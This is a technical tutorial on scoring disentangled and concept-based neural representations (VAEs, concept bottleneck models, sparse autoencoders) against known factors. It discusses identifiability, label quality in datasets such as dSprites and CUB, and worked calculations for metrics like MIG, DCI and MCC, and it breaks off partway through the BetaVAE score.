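# Evaluating disentangled and concept-based representations against known factors

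## What is being scored: factors, codes and concepts

Neural networks turn each input, such as an image or a sentence, into lists of numbers called representations. Researchers who want to understand or control a network often claim that some part of a representation stands for a property people have a word for, such as the colour of an object, stripes or the past tense. To check such a claim, they take data in which they know the property's true value for every example, and calculate how closely the network's numbers follow it.

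The usual teaching example is dSprites, a set of small pictures that each show one white shape on a black background. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) lists the settings a program used to draw them. It drew every combination of 3 shapes (square, ellipse, heart), 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis, which makes 737,280 images. A variant gives each shape a random colour. Suppose a network compresses every coloured picture into ten numbers. One of these numbers might rise only with the shape's size, or it might rise with some blend of size, redness and movement to the left. The network could rebuild the pictures equally well either way, so the quality of the rebuilt pictures can't show which is true, but anyone who has the drawing program's settings can find out by comparing them with the ten numbers.

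### Terms

A factor, or ground-truth factor, is a property that varies across the data and has a known true value for each example, such as size or colour. A code is one coordinate of a learned representation. A concept is a human-understandable property that someone says a representation encodes, so a factor is a concept with known labels. What people perceive can differ from what produced the data. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give the example of a colour-blind observer, who cannot tell apart some of the wavelengths that went into the image. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a label from a representation.

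A representation is disentangled if each of its codes depends on only one factor. Identifiability is a related but stricter mathematical notion that requires recovering the true factors up to a stated class of harmless changes. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) define it using an unknown process g, which turns factors z into an observation x = g(z), and an encoder f, which turns x into codes. The encoder identifies the factors up to a class of changes if the map from z to f(g(z)) belongs to that class.

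Whether codes count as recovering the factors depends on the class of transformations allowed between them. If the class contains only reordering and rescaling, the codes (−2 × position, 0.5 × size) count as full recovery of size and position. A wider class also allows any smooth, invertible function of a single factor, such as the cube of the size. The affine class allows every invertible linear mixture (plus a constant), so the codes size + position and size − position pass, although neither is meaningful on its own.

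### Four kinds of object

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a sample of that distribution. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises distributions that differ from a simple reference, normally a set of independent bell curves. Several variants strengthen or reshape the penalty in the hope that each factor will have its own code. The codes that researchers score are usually the means of the encoder's distributions. This matters because Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, found that the penalties mostly left the sampled codes uncorrelated, while in many models the means remained much more strongly correlated.

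A concept bottleneck model first predicts labelled concepts from the input and then predicts the task label from those concepts alone. The evaluation scores its concept layer. Training normally needs concept labels on every example. Kazhdan and colleagues point out that if the task depends on something the chosen concepts leave out, either the task predictions get worse or extra information gets into the concept layer. The second outcome is called leakage, which means that a concept's representation contains information beyond what that concept's true label carries.

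A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a network's activations (the numbers in one of its layers) that separates examples of a concept from other examples. A researcher finds it by fitting a linear classifier to the activations of a trained network, for example on pictures with and without stripes. Much of the appeal is that the network doesn't need to be retrained. However, Marconato and colleagues note that after-the-fact methods in general don't guarantee that the extracted concepts hold the same information as the network's own representation.

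A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also works on an already trained network, but without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few learned features, called latents, from a large dictionary. Someone then looks at the inputs that activate a latent and gives it a name, such as "past tense".

### Two communities, one question

Variational autoencoders belong to disentanglement learning. Researchers in this field wanted general-purpose representations and took much of their theory from signal separation. They worked largely on synthetic images with independent factors, so their metrics reward codes that separate those factors.

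Concept-based explanation began as a response to the limits of pixel-based explanations. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a red sports car that a classifier tags as "positive". A map of the important pixels does not show whether the classifier relied on the car, the redness or the sportiness. TCAV introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, and concept bottleneck models followed in 2020. Researchers in this field often had photographs with human annotations, so they mostly tested whether predicted concepts matched the annotations and whether models kept their task accuracy.

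As late as 2021, Kazhdan and colleagues wrote that the two fields were "typically not considered together". They argued that the labels used in practice are concepts. Outside synthetic data, nobody knows the true generating process, so annotators record the factors as they perceive them.

Disentanglement metrics do not carry over easily to concept-based models. In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) object that these metrics require one number per concept, sometimes require the ability to generate new examples on demand, and penalise correlation between concepts. In CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs, the true concept labels are highly correlated. But accuracy, the usual measure for concept-based models, also misses a lot. The same group trained two bottleneck models on a toy task with three independent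 concepts, one with concept outputs squashed into the range from 0 to 1 and the other with raw outputs. The models had the same accuracy, but the correlations between their learned concepts were significantly different.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a later addition to this line of work. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents them as a way to discover concepts that someone must define in advance for TCAV and bottleneck models. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats bottleneck models and SAEs as two versions of one operation, which splits activations into concept directions and the amount of each.

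### Why the data alone cannot settle it

A learning method may not arrive at the true factors, however good it is and however many pictures it is given. An example with two factors shows why.

Let z₁ be the size of a shape and z₂ its horizontal position, both measured from their averages, and let the drawing program pick them independently from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Now define two other quantities by rotating the pair through 45 degrees:

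u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian quantities zero covariance means independence, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A second program could pick u₁ and u₂ first, set the size to (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and the position to (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and then draw the shape. It would produce the same pictures as the first program, with the same frequencies.

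A representation with one code for size and one for position is disentangled with respect to the first program but entangled with respect to the second, where changing u₁ alone changes both codes. A method given only pictures has no basis for choosing between the two programs, however many pictures it gets. Replacing the 45 degrees with any other angle that is not a multiple of 90 gives another rival program, so there are infinitely many.

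One might suspect a trick of the Gaussian, whose cloud of points is round and looks the same after any rotation. The theorem is more general. It first appeared in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), and covers any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. The proof that Locatello and colleagues give reduces every case to the Gaussian one:

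1. Replace each factor's value by the share of values that fall below it. The results are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch each of these into a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate, using an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, so that every output draws on every factor.
4. Undo the stretching and then the first replacement.

The outcome has the same distribution as the original factors, and each of its components depends on all of them. The result is so broad because steps 1, 2 and 4 are nonlinear. If observations were a linear mixture of independent non-Gaussian factors, one could recover the factors, as older work on independent component analysis shows.

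Under the theorem, learning disentangled representations can still succeed in practice, but it requires either labels or assumptions built into the method that happen to suit the dataset. Locatello and colleagues looked for signs that existing methods had suitable assumptions by training more than 14,000 models, using six VAE-based methods on eight datasets with 50 random seeds (different random starting points). The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels.

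Estimates of how many labels are needed vary widely. In his doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) reports that labels on about 0.01% to 0.5% of the data, even imprecise ones, were enough to train and select disentangled representations on seven datasets. For a dataset the size of dSprites, that is about 74 to 3,700 images. Kazhdan and colleagues found that their bottleneck models and weakly supervised VAEs needed labels on almost 40% of the training points to get average concept accuracy above 60%. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because they come from different training set-ups and measures of success, but neither is a general estimate of how much labelling is needed.

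The same difficulty affects sparse autoencoders. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sets out, an SAE with encoder φ and decoder ψ minimises

E‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

over activations a. The first term is the rebuilding error and the second pushes most latents to zero. Many different sparse dictionaries can do about equally well on this sum, so a low value is no proof that the latents are the true concepts. Retraining bears this out: the same SAE with a different random seed can end up with very different concepts, as Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, stress.

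They also give an example that doesn't involve rotation. Suppose an activation takes the value u half the time and v the other half. There could be two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. Or concept a could be present three quarters of the time, producing u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept b is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both accounts predict the same even split between u and v. But someone who observes v can identify the concept with certainty under the first account, while under the second, a and b are equally likely.

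Labels remove this ambiguity for bottleneck models and CAVs because they fix in advance which concept the researcher is looking for. However, they do not control what other information the representation encodes along with that concept.

### Four claims that need four tests

The claim "the network has a size code" can mean at least four things. For each meaning, the table gives a test and an invented code or pair of codes that would fail that test.

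| Claim | Test | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| The concept can be decoded | Train a probe on the whole representation and measure its accuracy on new examples | Both codes follow position, and size is lost |
| It sits in one place | Compare the best single code with all the codes together | One code covers the small sizes and another the large ones |
| That place holds nothing else | Try to predict every other factor from the same code | The whole-number part of a code gives size and its decimals give position |
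| Changing that place changes only this concept | Set the code to a new value and measure every concept in the output | The code follows size alone, but later layers also use it to place the shape |

The second claim is completeness and the third is disentanglement, and neither implies the other. Locatello and colleagues drew this distinction in theory but were unsure whether it mattered for the VAEs they had trained, where the two properties seemed to go together. The distinction clearly matters for SAEs. Correlated factors also complicate the third test. If large shapes tend to sit on the left, even a code that represents only size will predict position better than chance, so a fair test compares it with how well the true size predicts position.

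The first three claims concern what goes into a code, and a researcher can test them by varying the pictures. The fourth concerns what the rest of the network does with the code, which a researcher can test only by changing the code's value directly.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran all four kinds of test on the same latents. They generated sentences from a grammar, which gave each sentence true labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and trained several types of SAE on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Probes recovered the concepts almost perfectly from the latents, and most latents were sensitive to only one concept. Each concept was spread across several latents, however, and a probe generally needed about ten before its accuracy levelled off. Steering, which here means setting the latent most correlated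 with a concept to a high value, raised the target concept but often shifted several unrelated ones as well. The researchers had predicted from the earlier results that steering might be too weak to move its target but would leave other concepts alone.

The experiment covers only four concepts in machine-made sentences. Its latents had also already failed on completeness, so it leaves open how latents that passed all of the first three tests would behave. It is still a counterexample to the common inference that a latent responding to only one concept will also change only that concept.

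## Choosing the reference labels and knowing what they can show

Every score compares a representation with labels, so the labels limit what the score can show. The labels can come from the program that generated the data or from people. A program's labels are exact, but its data are usually simple and tidy. People can label photographs of real things, but they make mistakes and disagree with each other.

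### Labels from a program

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) describe their dataset, *dSprites*, as a "unit test" of disentanglement. They added no noise to the images. Because the dataset includes every combination of factor values, a shape's size does not predict its position. If a code that supposedly represents size also predicts position, the representation has mixed the two factors, and a correlation in the data cannot explain it. The documentation lists colour as a sixth factor although every shape is white, so an evaluator who counts six factors will find colour missing from every representation.

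In *3D Shapes Dataset*, Burgess and Kim (2018) used the same design for coloured objects. They varied the hues of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation.

An exact label can still be hard to determine from the image, because it records a setting in the program that generated the image. In dSprites, a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so two images can look almost identical but have very different orientation labels. An encoder that gives them the same code gets a poor orientation score, even though it has lost almost no visible information.

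Independent factors make results easy to interpret, but they are rare outside such datasets. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues built variants of both datasets with a setting λ. The concepts are independent at λ = 0 and depend more strongly on one another as λ increases. An evaluator can use these variants to see how a score changes as the dependence grows, while the labels stay exact.

In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) also aimed for realism. They designed 24 scenes by hand, each with its own graph of causes and effects. They then drew values from each graph and rendered the results with software such as Blender and Unreal Engine 4. The scenes show people in rooms, physical processes such as a cylinder compressing a spring, robots handling objects, and city traffic. Users can change the graphs to suit the assumptions of the method they want to test.

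Chen and colleagues also trained a network directly on the true factor values. Other evaluators could usefully do the same. On three image scenes, this network's mean correlation coefficient (the average correlation between each factor and its matched code) was 0.99, while four methods that did not train on the factor values averaged between 0.26 and 0.58. The factors were clearly readable from those images, so the low scores are due to the methods. But on the pictures of people, even the network trained on the true values explained only about 65% of the variance in the factors on average, so a mediocre score there is much harder to interpret. The simulations also lack natural noise, such as differences between cameras, and the hand-made graphs may not resemble the causes at work in real scenes.

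For language models, researchers can generate text from a grammar, as Mueller and colleagues did, much as a drawing program generates images. The labels are exact, and the researcher can set how often two labels occur together. This control matters because, as Mueller and colleagues object, researchers typically evaluate each feature in isolation and implicitly assume that concepts are independent. However, the generated language is narrow. If a grammar expresses positive sentiment through a short list of adjectives, a latent that detects only those adjectives will score as well as one that tracks sentiment in general.

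### Labels from people

CUB, the collection of bird photographs, is the main dataset for concept bottleneck models. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, took its attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled the photographs. Five workers marked the positions of the body parts in each photograph, but *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) explains that only one judged the attributes, with a certainty score from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). Wah and colleagues warned that part and attribute labels contain more error and subjectivity than species labels.

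Most work on bottleneck models uses a processed version of these labels. *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024) describes the usual steps. Researchers take a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then keep only the attributes present in at least 10 species after the vote, which leaves 112 of the original 312.

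The vote removes many one-off mistakes, but it also changes what the label means. A crow whose wings are hidden behind a branch is now labelled as having visible black wings. The species also now determines all 112 yes-or-no concept labels, so the 200 species produce at most 200 different patterns of labels, which carry at most log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits of information. A network that recognises the species can get every concept right without detecting the wings. High concept accuracy on the voted labels is therefore weak evidence that a network detects the named parts.

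Caltech, which hosts CUB, also warns that the dataset's images overlap with ImageNet, a large photo collection used to pretrain many vision networks. A network pretrained on ImageNet may therefore have seen the test photographs before. These weaknesses still matter because new work continues to use CUB. *CBM-Bench* (2026) evaluates bottleneck models on it and on two other photo collections, Pascal-Part and PartImageNet.

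CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, is far larger, but less is known about its labels. According to *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), CelebA's creators said a professional labelling company produced the labels, but they didn't describe the process or estimate the labels' accuracy. Some attributes, such as "pointy nose" and "oval face", have no obvious boundary.

| Label set | Factors or concepts | Size | Main weakness |
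|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Shape, size, orientation, horizontal and vertical position | 737,280 images | Simple pictures, independent factors |
| 3dshapes | Floor, wall and object hue, size, shape, orientation | 480,000 images | Simple pictures, independent factors |
| CausalVerse | Usually 3 to about 100 variables per scene, such as mass, speed or pose | About 200,000 images and 140,000 videos | Hand-made causes, no natural noise |
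| CUB | 312 yes-or-no attributes, often cut to 112 | 11,788 photographs of 200 species | One crowd worker's judgement per photograph, or a vote that ignores the photograph |
| CelebA | 40 yes-or-no attributes | 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people | Unknown labelling process and accuracy |
| Text from a grammar | Voice, tense, sentiment, domain | As many sentences as the grammar can produce | Narrow, artificial language |

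### Three readings of a mismatch

With dSprites, a researcher knows which factors produced the pictures, but not which concepts a network trained on them has learned. For a network trained on photographs or web text, there is no official list of either the factors or the concepts. Without a list of the network's concepts, a low score is ambiguous in both cases.

Suppose no latent in an SAE matches the label "hooked beak". The network may represent beak shape, in which case the SAE has failed to isolate it. Or the network may recognise hawks by their outline and plumage and never represent the beak, leaving nothing for the SAE to isolate. The label may also be at the wrong level of detail, because the network has one feature for slightly curved beaks and another for strongly curved ones. The score can be equally low in all three cases.

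A probe on the network's original activations can narrow this down. If the probe cannot predict the label, the network probably doesn't represent the concept, or the labels are too poor to reveal it. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, although the network may not use it. The evaluator can then try small groups of latents instead of single ones, and merge or split the labels. If two latents together predict "hooked beak" well, that would suggest that the latents and the label differ in their level of detail. Even so, deciding whether the method failed or the label was unsuitable is partly a matter of choice, because many different dictionaries can fit the same activations about equally well.

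### A circuit with four factors and two degrees of freedom

The level of detail can be unclear even when everyone agrees on the facts. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a current flowing through a resistor. Instruments can measure four quantities: the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR.

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how strongly the resistance changes with temperature. The temperature and the current together determine the resistance and the voltage. If R₀ = 100 ohms, T₀ = 20 °C and α = 0.004 per degree, then at 45 °C and 0.2 amperes the resistance is 100 × (1 + 0.004 × 25) = 110 ohms and the voltage is 0.2 × 110 = 22 volts.

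Joshi and colleagues call the number of factors that can vary freely the effective dimensionality. If d factors obey k independent smooth constraints, then

d_eff = d − k.

For the circuit, this gives 4 − 2 = 2. Correlation alone does not lower the number. If a thermostat makes temperature and current tend to rise together, both still count as long as neither fully determines the other.

Now suppose that a representation has codes for T, R and I but none for V. Whether this is a failure depends on the claim being tested. The representation does preserve all information about the circuit, because V is I times R, and T and I alone would have been enough. But it would be false to claim that the network has a voltage code that an engineer could read or adjust directly. A method that does find a code for V has not made a mistake, even though V is redundant.

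Counting codes is not enough either. The pair (T, R) has two codes, which equals the effective dimensionality, but T already determines R, so the pair leaves out the current. An evaluator needs to know the laws to tell this pair from (T, I). Metric scores cannot replace that knowledge, since Joshi and colleagues found that no existing metric detects redundancy that involves several factors jointly, as voltage's does.

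### What imperfect labels do to a score

Natural labels are rarely linked by exact laws, but they are often strongly correlated, as in CUB. If two yes-or-no labels agree on 90% of the images, a code that follows only the first is right about the second 90% of the time. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) reports this kind of effect in trained models. When the experiment raised the rate at which a number concept and a colour concept occurred together from 0% to 100%, concept accuracy also rose, because a model could predict the number from the colour. Scores that penalise dependence between codes can instead fall as the correlation rises.

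The evaluator also has to find out why factors are correlated, because a table of correlations does not show the cause. Marconato and colleagues point out that correlated factors can sometimes be changed independently, for example when the correlation comes from how the data was collected. A good representation should then keep them separate. But heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so a representation in which the colour stays fixed while the temperature rises would be wrong.

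Missing labels can make a score too high or too low. The CUB attributes describe birds but not the water or branches behind them. If a code responds to a mixture of webbed feet and open water, an evaluation with CUB labels can't directly detect the water, so the code may look more disentangled than it is. A latent that responds only to the water will look meaningless or, because water goes with certain species, like a poor detector of webbed feet. The filter that removes rare attributes creates the same problem for latents that respond to a feature found in only a few species.

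Random labelling errors put a ceiling on accuracy. Let workers get a share e of yes-or-no labels wrong at random, and let a code be right about the true property with probability a. The code then agrees with the labels at a rate of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With a label error rate of e = 0.10, a perfect code scores only 90%, and a code that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to four, so good representations become harder to rank. Systematic errors are worse, because if workers regularly call dark brown wings black, a network trained on their labels can learn the same error, and its score will go up.

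Label noise can also make a clean code look contaminated. When concepts are correlated, the label for a code's own concept sets the baseline for how well the code should predict the other concepts. A noisy label predicts them less well than the true property would, so a code that tracks the property accurately may exceed the baseline. The evaluator may then conclude that the code contains extra information about the other concepts.

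### Whose concepts count

People can also disagree without anyone being wrong. Two careful workers can draw the line between a brown and an orange belly in different places, so a score against one worker's labels partly measures agreement with how that worker uses the words.

Marconato and colleagues define a good concept relative to a particular person. In their view, concepts are for communication between a machine and that person, so evaluation should measure how well the machine's concepts match the person's own. For example, a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" in an explanation that a patient would not understand.

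Marconato and colleagues describe the match between a person's concepts and a machine's codes, which they call alignment, by imagining a set of knobs. Each knob changes one concept in the input while the person watches the codes. If turning the colour knob changes one code, and the other knobs leave that code alone, the person can name it "colour". Disentanglement already requires this, but alignment also requires the code to move, on average, in a consistent direction as the concept increases. A code that depends only on temperature is disentangled, but if it outputs 0.7 at 10 °C, 0.1 at 20 °C and 0.9 at 30 °C, nobody could guess its output at 25 °C. When several concepts belong together, such as the coordinates of a position, Marconato and colleagues relax the rule and match a block of codes to a block of concepts.

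This approach resolves the cases of the colour-blind observer and the circuit by using the intended user's concepts. It is also expensive, because crowd workers lack the knowledge for fields such as medicine. Marconato and colleagues doubt that labels from online resources or language models can guarantee a match with a specific person's concepts. They suggest training on general labels first and then adjusting with a few from the user, but leave open how to measure alignment without a full set of that user's labels. Alignment doesn't have to be perfect. An explanation of why an apple counts as ripe requires a shared concept of red, but not of blue.

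Alignment and faithfulness are separate properties. The concepts that an outside method extracts from a trained network can match the user's vocabulary exactly and still misrepresent how the network reaches its output.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* gives human labels a smaller role. It uses the concept directions of a trained bottleneck model as a reference for an SAE, but only as a "partial sanity check". A good SAE should be able to rebuild the labelled concepts from a small subset of its latents, while the remaining latents can represent things that nobody labelled. If no latents line up with any recognisable concept, that is a reason to doubt the whole dictionary.

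Even this modest check needs a comparison with chance. One of the paper's measures, coverage, is the share of the labelled concept directions that non-negative mixtures of the SAE's directions can reproduce. On CUB, with activations from the image network ResNet-50, a trained SAE had a coverage of 0.25 and an untrained, random one had 0.65. Random directions are spread throughout the space, so it is easier to build almost any other direction from them. The trained SAE did better on a second measure, the share of variance in the bottleneck model's concept activations that the SAE's latents could predict, but only by 0.96 to 0.85.

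The two positions suit different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. If someone wants to explain a decision to a user, a concept that the user misunderstands has failed, whatever its role in the network. If someone wants to discover what a network represents, a latent without a matching label may be the interesting result. Here a match is evidence for the SAE, provided a random SAE does clearly worse, while an unmatched latent is weak evidence by itself. However, the partial check sets no limit on how many labelled concepts the dictionary can miss before it fails. Its reference is also a trained model, which inherits the errors in its labels.

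### Documenting a label set before scoring

Most of these problems are easier to deal with before there is a score to defend. An evaluator can write the following down in advance:

1. State the claim and the intended user. "The activations contain voltage" and "one code follows voltage" need different tests, and a doctor and a patient need different labels.
2. Record where each label came from. For program labels, give the settings and check whether they are visible in the output. For human labels, give the number and expertise of the annotators, the treatment of uncertain answers, and any voting or filtering. On CUB, say whether the labels belong to the photograph or to the species.
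3. Count the examples for each label value and for each pair of values. If every black-winged bird in the set also has a black tail, no score can separate the two.
4. Predict each label from all the others together, with a model that can handle nonlinear relations. A table of pairwise correlations can miss a law such as V = IR. List the known constraints, work out the effective dimensionality where the factors are continuous, and note which correlations come from real causes and which from the way the data were collected.
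5. Ask a second person to label a random sample independently. Their rate of disagreement gives a rough idea of the highest score that a perfect representation could get.
6. Train a model directly on the labels and report its score on new examples. If it also does badly, a low score for another method says little about that method.
7. List obvious properties that have no label, such as the background, and check whether the network could have seen the test examples during pretraining.
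8. Decide what a mismatch will count as, and which further test would separate a failed method from an absent concept or a label at the wrong level of detail.

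## Calculating the standard disentanglement scores

Once the labels are settled, an evaluator runs each example through the encoder and records its codes next to its true factor values. The evaluator then computes most scores in two steps. The first is to fill in a table with one row per code and one column per factor, where a large entry means that the code and the factor are closely related. The second is to reduce the table to a single number.

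That number measures disentanglement if the second step works along the rows, since each row shows which factors one code carries. If the step works down the columns, the number measures completeness, which depends on which codes carry a given factor. Many papers call these properties modularity and compactness, and some use "disentanglement" for either.

In their study of VAEs, Locatello and colleagues compared seven metrics published from 2017 to 2019. Four of them (MIG, modularity, SAP and DCI) use such a table. For these four, they also tried every combination of the metrics' methods for filling in the table and for reducing it to a score.

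### Mutual information: MIG and modularity

Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is. For a factor z that takes the value v with probability p(v), it is

H(z) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

measured in bits. The three shapes in dSprites are equally common, so the entropy of shape is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing a code c reduces that uncertainty:

I(c; z) = H(z) − H(z | c).

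Suppose a code separates squares from the other shapes but doesn't distinguish ellipses from hearts. No uncertainty remains for squares, and one bit remains for the other two thirds of the images, so H(z | c) ≈ 0.67 bits and the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. Mutual information is zero only if the code and factor are independent, and it reaches H(z) when the code fully determines the factor. It captures relationships of any form, including nonlinear ones.

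The mutual information gap (MIG) addresses the question of whether one code carries a factor much better than any other code does. For each of the K factors, the evaluator finds the two codes with the highest mutual information, takes the difference, and divides by the factor's entropy:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(best code; zₖ) − I(second-best code; zₖ)] / H(zₖ).

If the code above is the best code for shape and the second-best carries 0.20 bits, shape contributes (0.92 − 0.20)/1.58 ≈ 0.45 to the average.

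Suppose the encoder copies a factor equally into two codes. Both codes have mutual information H(z) with the factor, so the gap is (H(z) − H(z))/H(z) = 0. Even if each copy contains only that factor, so that the representation is perfectly disentangled, the factor contributes nothing to MIG. Three or ten copies also give zero. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such metrics, notes that a score of this kind cannot show how far a representation is from being compact.

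The modularity score works on the rows of the same table. It measures how little a code carries besides its main factor. If mᵢₖ is the mutual information between code i and factor k, and θᵢ is the largest entry in row i, the code's score is

1 − Σ mᵢₖ² / (θᵢ² (K − 1)),

where the sum leaves out the main factor. The modularity score is the average over codes. With five factors, a code that carries 1 bit about size, 0.5 bits about position and nothing else scores 1 − 0.25/4 ≈ 0.94. This is lenient for a code with half as much information about a second factor as about its main one. The squaring and the division by K − 1 both shrink the penalty.

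Computing mutual information for continuous codes also requires choosing how to estimate it. Locatello and colleagues sorted each code's values from 10,000 examples into 20 bins, then counted how often each bin occurred with each factor value.

### Prediction: SAP and DCI

The separated attribute predictability score (SAP) uses the same gap as MIG, but fills in the table by prediction. For a continuous factor, each entry is the share of the factor's variance that a linear regression can predict from one code alone. For a categorical factor, it is a classifier's score. The evaluator then averages the gaps:

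SAP = (1/K) Σₖ (largest entry in column k − second-largest entry).

SAP thus tests whether one code is a much better linear predictor of the factor than any other.

DCI (disentanglement, completeness, informativeness) instead trains probes on all the codes at once. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, restate the original 2018 procedure for L codes and K factors:

1. For each factor, train a probe to predict it from all the codes. The original choices were Lasso, a linear regression that pushes most weights to zero, and random forests, which combine many decision trees.
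2. Measure how much each code contributed to each prediction. Scale these importances so that they add up to 1 for every factor, and call them Rᵢₖ.
3. Divide each row by its sum to get shares Pᵢₖ. The code's disentanglement is Dᵢ = 1 + Σₖ Pᵢₖ log_K Pᵢₖ, which is 1 if only one factor uses the code and 0 if all factors use it equally.
4. Average the Dᵢ with weights ρᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ Rᵢₖ, so that a code which no probe uses has no effect.
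5. For each factor, compute completeness from its column, Cₖ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢₖ log_L Rᵢₖ, and take the plain average.
6. For informativeness, subtract each probe's prediction error from 1 and average over factors.

The logarithms have base K in step 3 and base L in step 5, so both scores run from 0 to 1.

Take three codes and two factors, size and position, with these importances:

| | Size | Position | Row shares | Dᵢ | Weight ρᵢ |
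|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.50 |
| Code 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.25 |
| Code 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

For code 2, the calculation is D₂ = 1 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 1 − 0.464 − 0.258 = 0.278. The weighted average is

D = 0.50 × 0.531 + 0.25 × 0.278 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.585.

Completeness (C) is 1 minus the ratio of a column's entropy to the maximum for three codes, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The size column (0.9, 0.1, 0) has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so its C is 1 − 0.469/1.585 ≈ 0.70. The position column (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) has an entropy of 1.361 bits, so its C is 1 − 1.361/1.585 ≈ 0.14. The mean completeness is about 0.42.

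Completeness is lower because position is split between codes 2 and 3. The split barely affects disentanglement, because both codes mainly encode position. We can isolate the effect of the split by removing the mixing, which changes the rows to (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). Disentanglement then rises to 1, but completeness reaches only 0.68. A representation with more active codes than independent factors cannot have perfect scores on both.

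The reduction step alone can change the conclusion. SAP's rule, applied to the original importances, gives gaps of 0.8 for size and 0.1 for position, which average 0.45. The modularity rule gives a nearly perfect 0.98. DCI disentanglement is 0.585, even though it and modularity both measure whether each code captures a single factor. Scores from different metrics therefore cannot be compared numerically, even when they describe the same property.

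### Regression and matching: R² and MCC

R² needs no table. The evaluator trains a probe, usually linear, to predict each factor from all the codes together, and computes

R² = 1 − Σ (true value − prediction)² / Σ (true value − average value)²

on new examples. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Averaged over factors, R² measures how much of the factors a linear readout can recover. It contains no information about which codes the readout uses.

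The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) does depend on individual codes. The table holds the absolute correlation between every factor and every code. An algorithm called Hungarian matching then pairs factors with codes so that no code serves two factors and the total correlation is as high as possible. With equal numbers of factors and codes, the formula in Joshi and colleagues amounts to

MCC = (1/K) max over pairings π of Σₖ |corr(zₖ, c_π(k))|.

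A simpler calculation takes each factor's best code and averages those correlations, but it allows one code to count several times. Suppose that size and position are independent, and the correlations are as follows:

| | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Code 2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Code 1 is the best code for both factors, so the simple average is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.70. With one-to-one matching, assigning code 1 to size gives a total of 0.8 + 0 = 0.8, and assigning it to position gives 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The matching uses the higher total, which leaves size with its second-best code and gives an MCC of 1.1/2 = 0.55. Only the one-to-one version penalizes the representation for using a single code for two factors. A report should state which version it used, especially when it scores an SAE with thousands of latents.

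Both versions can use either Pearson or Spearman correlation. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. Spearman correlation first replaces values with their ranks, so any relationship that always rises or always falls counts as perfect.

### Fixing a factor: BetaVAE, FactorVAE and IRS

Three older scores require the evaluator to be able to hold one factor fixed and vary the others, which is easy with dSprites but impossible with a collection of bird photographs.

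The BetaVAE score is the accuracy of a classifier that has to work out which factor the evaluator held fixed. Locatello and colleagues computed it as follows:

1. Choose a factor at random, say size, and draw 64 pairs of images that all have the same size but differ at random in everything else.
2. For each code, average the absolute difference within the pairs: eᵢ = (1/64) Σ |cᵢ(first image) − cᵢ(second image)|. A code that follows only size will have an average near zero.
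3. Use the list of averages as one training example, with "size" as the correct answer.
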